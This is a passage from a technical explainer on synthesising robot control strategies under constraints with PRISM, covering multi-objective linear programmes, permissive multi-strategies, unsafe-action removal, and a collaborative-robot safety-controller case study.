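Forejt and colleagues turn the query into a *linear programme*, which means choosing numbers that minimise a weighted sum while satisfying linear equations and inequalities. In the usual formulation, the numbers are how often, on average, the robot takes each action in each state. For the library robot, let s, l and r be the expected number of times it takes the short route, takes the long route and recovers from a skid:

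minimise 2s + 6l + 5r

subject to s + l = 1, r = 0.1s, r ≤ 0.05 and s, l, r ≥ 0

Here s + l = 1 because the robot leaves the dock exactly once, and r = 0.1s because it skids on a tenth of its short trips. The risk limit is r ≤ 0.05. The solution is s = l = 0.5 and r = 0.05, with a total of 4.25. To get the strategy, the tool divides each action's value by the sum of the values for all actions in that state, which gives each route a probability of 0.5.

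A larger model has one such equation per state, and each additional limit adds only one inequality, so the computing time is polynomial in the size of the model. It can be doubly exponential in the size of a temporal-logic formula, but this is also true with a single objective.

PRISM's default method instead solves a series of ordinary problems by value iteration. Each one minimises a weighted sum, C(σ) + K · V(σ), just as a penalty would. Take the earlier strategies X (cost 30, risk 20%), Y (cost 60, risk 12%) and Z (cost 80, risk 1%), with a limit of 15%. In outline, the search goes like this:

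1. With K = 0, the optimum is X, which is too risky.
2. With a very large K, the optimum is Z, which is safer than necessary.
3. X and Z have equal totals when K is about 263. No strategy has a lower total at this K, so no strategy lies below the line between X and Z.
4. The point on that line with a risk of 15% is the mixture of X and Z from earlier, with a cost of about 43.

If the tool had found a strategy below the line in step 3, it would have continued with the lines from that strategy to X and to Z. So the tool also uses penalties, but it finds their sizes itself and can mix the resulting strategies to reach the limit exactly.

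Rewards that can grow forever cause a problem for these queries. For example, a robot might be required to stay on task with probability 0.99999 and also collect an expected reward of at least 1,000. If it can leave its task for a loop that earns 1 per step forever, a one-in-a-million chance of doing so makes its expected reward infinite, so it meets any reward target while almost never earning anything. Forejt and colleagues exclude queries where this can happen.

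### The cleaning robots with visible dirt

PRISM accepts multi-objective queries only for MDPs, so the strategy has to be able to observe the dirt flags. A limit on the probability that any flag ever comes on would be useless, since at least one is almost certain to. A limit D on the expected number of flagged room-hours makes more sense:

```
multi(R{"energy"}min=? [ C ],
      R{"dirt"}<=D [ C ],
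      P>=1 [ safe U finished ])
```

Here `safe` means that the battery has charge and the robot is not in an occupied room, and `finished` means that the robot is at its station at time T with enough charge. Both are now hard requirements, the dirt has a limit, and only the energy is left to minimise.

PRISM doesn't support state rewards in these queries, and both energy and dirt are state rewards in the study. The engineer can attach them to actions instead. The robot leaves each state exactly once, so a cost on the move out of a state gives the same total as a cost on the state itself. Every possible move needs its own item:

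```
rewards "dirt"
  [at0] d1=true : 1;
  [at1] d1=true : 1;
  // ... one line for each move and each room
  [fin] d1=true & t=T : 1;
endrewards
```

The last item relies on the repaired clock, which runs to T + 1. Without the condition `t=T`, `fin` would repeat forever and keep adding to the total. Two robots and seven places allow up to 42 joint moves, each with its own items. To avoid writing items for every joint move, the engineer can split each hour into a move and a separate bookkeeping action that carries all the items, but this roughly doubles the number of states.

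PRISM's *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning* uses action rewards to count a drone's visits to restricted zones as it surveys a road network. The count uses the item `[fly] roz : 1`, and a Pareto query weighs the visits against mission time. It is easy to leave a move out of such a count, as the printed model does. A drone arriving at a waypoint leaves its approach point by the action `camera`, which has no such item, so arriving through a restricted zone adds nothing to the count, although leaving through one does.

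Making the flags visible also changes what the robot does. In the four-step school, suppose the robot goes to the room only when the flag is on and it can still get home by time 4. This adds about 0.1 to the energy total, and the flag is on for about 0.24 hours on average. A timetable with one fixed visit adds 1 to the energy total, and the flag is on for about 0.20 hours. Both meet a limit of 0.25, so waiting for the flag would be the better solution to the query because it uses less energy. As before, waiting suits spills but not the hygiene limit.

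For the hygiene limit, it is better to make the exact dirt counters visible. Nothing is then random, and an ordinary minimum-reward query with "until" can require every counter to stay below its limit. Four rooms with a limit of 12, a four-unit battery and a 24-hour schedule give at most 12⁴ × 5 × 25, or about 2.6 million, permitted states. The robot's position adds no states because the robot is always in the room whose counter is at zero. PRISM can handle ordinary MDPs of that size, but each extra room can multiply the number of states by 12, so the method would probably fail for the 11-room building.

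### Tasks that never end

The cleaning model needs a schedule of fixed length because its costs would otherwise add up forever. *MULTIGAIN 2.0* (Bals, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for a fixed length by optimising the average reward per step. This extension of PRISM can also require a temporal-logic formula to hold with a given probability, and limit the share of time the robot spends in certain states.

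In one example, a robot moves around a 3-by-3 grid with two burning cells and a watering can. It must fetch the can before it visits a burning cell, and it must spend at least 25% of its time at home. It earns a reward of 1 for each step in a burning cell, and the highest possible average reward is 0.5.

The strategy behind this number is odd because it contains two separate loops, one at the fires and one at home, and the robot never leaves whichever loop it enters. The numbers are consistent with the robot entering each loop in half of the runs. In the home loop it has to keep stepping out and back, so it spends 50% of its time at home in those runs and none in the others, for an average of 25%. An engineer who wants a single pattern of behaviour can use the keyword `unichain`, and `detmulti` restricts the search to deterministic strategies with finite memory.

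Bals and colleagues ran queries with a reward to maximise on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, using a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory. The queries took between 107 and 883 seconds on average, depending on the formula.

### Costs for permitted behaviour

A hard requirement can go together with penalties if the penalties apply only to behaviour that the requirement permits. Almagor, Kupferman and Velner (2016), in *Minimizing Expected Cost Under Hard Boolean Constraints, with Applications to Quantitative Synthesis*, define the cost of a strategy like this:

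- If every path satisfies the requirement, the cost is the expected average cost per step.
- If any path violates it, the cost is infinite.

In one of their examples, a chip must answer requests correctly, and no saving in power can justify a wrong answer. Among the correct designs, the best one changes its signals as rarely as possible, because each change uses power. A small automaton detects these changes and adds a cost for each. For a cleaning robot, the battery rule could be the requirement, and the costs could penalize going back and forth between two rooms.

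"Every path" is stricter than PRISM's "with probability 1". A robot that keeps trying a sticky door until it opens gets through with probability 1, but there is one path on which the door never opens. For a schedule of fixed length, the two conditions are the same because every path has a probability above zero.

Almagor and colleagues show that finding the lowest cost is in NP ∩ coNP, so it is probably easier than the hardest problems in NP. If the requirement is a temporal-logic formula, finding the lowest cost takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as does finding any correct strategy. Minimising the cost as well therefore doesn't put the problem in a harder class.

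However, there may be no best strategy. In one of their examples, the system can rest at a cost of 1 per step, but it must reach a certain state repeatedly. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5. A fallback always satisfies the requirement, but costs 10 per step from then on. A strategy with finite memory must use the fallback after some fixed number of failures in a row. That many will eventually occur, so its average cost is 10. A strategy that allows more and more failures over time can bring the average arbitrarily close to 1, but never exactly to 1. A cleaning schedule always has a best strategy because there are only finitely many timetables to choose from.

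### Penalties for forbidding an action

In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) use "penalty" to mean a number assigned to forbidding an action. Their method produces a *multi-strategy*, which permits a set of actions in each state instead of prescribing one. The requirement has to hold whichever permitted actions the robot takes. Among the multi-strategies that ensure this, they look for the one with the lowest total penalty, so that the robot keeps as much freedom as possible.

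If a skid carries a penalty of 20 minutes, the library robot's planner chooses the short route and accepts a 10% risk of skidding, which exceeds the 5% limit. In permissive synthesis, a multi-strategy that always permits both routes would break the limit, because the robot could take the short one every time. A deterministic multi-strategy therefore has to forbid the short route, however large the penalty for forbidding it.

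A randomised multi-strategy can do better here by permitting both routes on half of the trips and only the long one on the other half. The robot then takes the short route at most half the time, which keeps the risk within 5%, and the expected penalty is half as large.

This freedom is useful when conditions change during operation. In Dräger and colleagues' example, a robot has to reach its goal in at most 5 expected moves while a second robot sometimes gets in the way. Under the best single strategy, the robot goes south and then east, which takes 3.5 expected moves. Going east and then south takes 5, which is within the limit, so the multi-strategy permits both directions at the start. If the way south is blocked, the robot can go east without a new plan.

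Dräger and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard and solve it with a mixed-integer linear programme. The solver finds increasingly permissive multi-strategies as it runs, so an engineer short of time can stop it early.

### Removing unsafe moves before planning

An engineer can also delete unsafe actions from the model. Schnittka and Gleirscher leave out every joint move that sends two robots to the same place, so no strategy can include such a move. Giaquinta and colleagues treat the battery similarly in their drone model.

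It isn't enough to delete the move that causes the violation. Suppose three rooms lie in a row beyond the station, the battery holds 4 units, and each step in a room uses one. A robot in room 2 with 1 unit left will run out whether it stays or moves to either neighbouring room. If the engineer deletes these three moves, the robot has none left. The moves that lead to this state have to go as well, which suggests the following procedure:

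1. Delete every action that could lead to an unsafe state.
2. Treat every state without any remaining actions as unsafe.
3. Repeat until nothing changes.

If the procedure keeps the initial state, the remaining strategies are exactly those that are certain to be safe. If it removes the initial state, no such strategy exists.

In the row of rooms, the robot needs at least 1 unit in room 1, 2 in room 2 and 3 in room 3. Starting with 4 units, it would arrive in room 3 with only 1, so it can never go there. Cleaning room 3 would require a 6-unit battery. The engineer learns this before planning, but the room stays dirty with the current battery.

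Room bookings can also trap a robot. Suppose room 1 is in use from 8:00 to 10:00. A robot in room 2 at 7:00 has at most 2 units of charge and can't get home through room 1 until 10:00, so its battery runs out at 9:00. The procedure therefore deletes any move that would put the robot in room 2 at 7:00.

An engineer who deletes moves by hand may overlook such a trap. By default, PRISM adds a loop to any state without moves. In the cleaning model, this loop stops the clock, so the robot never reaches time T and the strategy has infinite cost. But if the query uses `C`, which only adds up costs, a trapped robot may incur no further costs, and the strategy that trapped it may look best.

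Like any hard requirement, the procedure also rules out every strategy with some risk, however small, including X, Y and Z.

In a POMDP, states with the same observation must offer the same actions, so the engineer can delete actions based only on what the strategy observes. The observed time, position and charge are enough to decide which actions to delete for the battery and occupied-room requirements, but not for requirements that depend on the hidden dirt.

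### A robot arm, a welder and an operator

Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, applied several of these ideas to a factory cell at a British company, where an operator, a robot arm and a spot welder work on the same parts. A range finder and a light barrier trigger an emergency stop if the operator gets too close to the active machines. Gleirscher and Calinescu wanted a controller that had more options, such as slowing the arm, switching off the welder or asking the operator to leave, and that could then resume work.

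Gleirscher and Calinescu's MDP includes human errors and sensor faults. With probability 0.1, the operator enters the cell while the machines are active, and the range finder misses this with probability 0.05. If the controller doesn't respond in time to an operator close to the welder, an accident follows with probability 0.2. These numbers are guesses, because the researchers had no data from the factory.

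They handled the goals in different ways:

| Goal | How they handled it |
|---|---|
| The arm makes only movements that suit the current safety mode | unavailable actions |
| High productivity, little disruption and nuisance | action rewards |
| Low risk while a hazard is present | action rewards |
| The work cycle can finish and doesn't get stuck early | verification of the MDP |
| No accident before a hazard is over | verification of the finished strategy |

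The safety modes in effect remove actions temporarily. For example, the arm can move to the shared workbench by itself in normal mode or with limited force, but not when the operator is guiding it by hand. State rewards would have been the natural way to measure exposure to risk, but PRISM's limits ruled them out. Instead, a welding step with the operator too close adds 10 to the risk measure, and moving the arm to the welder adds 5.

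Gleirscher and Calinescu list queries that maximise productivity under limits on risk and severity, but their experiments used three queries without such limits. They then computed the probability of avoiding an accident from each hazardous state that the strategy could reach. Their largest model had 21,670 states and 102,263 transitions, and gave these results:

| Optimised quantities | Lowest probability of no accident | Mean | Synthesis time |
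|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to reduce risk, chance of finishing | 0 | 0.94 | 38 s |
| Productivity, chance of finishing | 0 | 0.72 | 37 s |
| Controller's effort and nuisance | 1 | 1 | 51 s |

The most productive strategy made an accident certain from at least one hazardous state, as nothing in its query counted against accidents. The strategy in the last row avoided accidents completely, although its query didn't limit them either. Gleirscher and Calinescu explain that the query rewarded only the controller's actions, so the controller didn't have to compete with the operator and the machines for the next move. An explicit limit would have achieved this result more reliably.

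The figures should be read with some caution. The same results give a minimum of 0.93 over all strategies for the full model, and no single strategy should fall below that. The optimiser also chose some of the operator's moves, so the results hold only if the operator behaves as the strategy assumes.

They checked for accidents after synthesis because PRISM restricts how multi-objective queries can be combined with constraints. In *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues (2022) combined synthesis and checking using a tool called EvoChecker. It replaces the controller's choices with parameters, so each setting gives a Markov chain on which a model checker can test any mixture of constraints. An evolutionary algorithm then varies the best settings.

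Their search had one hard constraint, that the process must never get stuck before the end of a work cycle. It optimised productivity, nuisance and a weighted sum of the risks from the different hazards, so risk could still be traded against the other two. They list a minimum probability of avoiding accidents as a possible constraint but did not use it in the search. They translated the chosen controller into code and tested it in a detailed simulation of the cell. Stefanakos, Calinescu and colleagues later used probabilistic model checking to produce a controller for a mobile robot working alongside a person (*Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*).

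### Constraints when the dirt is hidden

PRISM has no multi-objective queries for POMDPs, but in the cleaning-robot example the engineer can replace each hidden flag with a visible counter k, the number of steps since a robot was last in the room. This works because the belief about a flag depends only on k. With a flag probability of 0.05 per step, the room then adds 1 − 0.95ᵏ to the expected flagged room-hours at every step.

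The result is an ordinary MDP without randomness, so a multi-objective query can limit the expected dirt. The strategy still can't react to a flag, because the model no longer contains one. This method needs about as many states as the exact dirt counters, so the engineer might as well use those for the hygiene limit. The method is more useful for spills, where the flag represents something truly random.

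The replacement stops working if the robot has a dirt sensor, because the belief then depends on every reading. The number of possible beliefs can grow exponentially with the number of readings, and a linear programme would need variables for each belief.

Schnittka and Gleirscher suggest trying EvoChecker for POMDPs. For the cleaning robots, the parameters could be the 24 moves of a timetable. The search could then test each candidate it tries against the exact dirt counters, which is much quicker than synthesising a timetable on a fine grid. With six places there are up to 6²⁴, or about 5 × 10¹⁸, timetables, so the search would cover only a tiny fraction of them. It couldn't prove that its best timetable is optimal or, if it found none that met the constraints, that none exists.

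### When to use which method

Each method is preferable to penalties under different conditions:

| Method | Preferable to penalties when |
|---|---|
| Multi-objective query | the requirement limits a probability or an average, the strategy can observe the full state, and a randomised strategy is acceptable |
| Hard requirement with costs | at least one strategy is certain to comply, and the remaining costs concern only permitted behaviour |
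| Permissive synthesis | actions may become unavailable during operation and there is no time to plan again |
| Action removal | the strategy can observe everything that makes a move unsafe, and some strategy carries no risk |
| Evolutionary search | the constraints don't fit any PRISM query, checking a candidate is quick, and a good strategy is enough |

An engineer can also combine these methods with penalties. For the cleaning robots, deleting unsafe moves would enforce the requirements on the battery, the occupied rooms and the return to the station, even in the POMDP. The penalty of 10,000,000 would then be unnecessary, and only the dirt penalty would need tuning.
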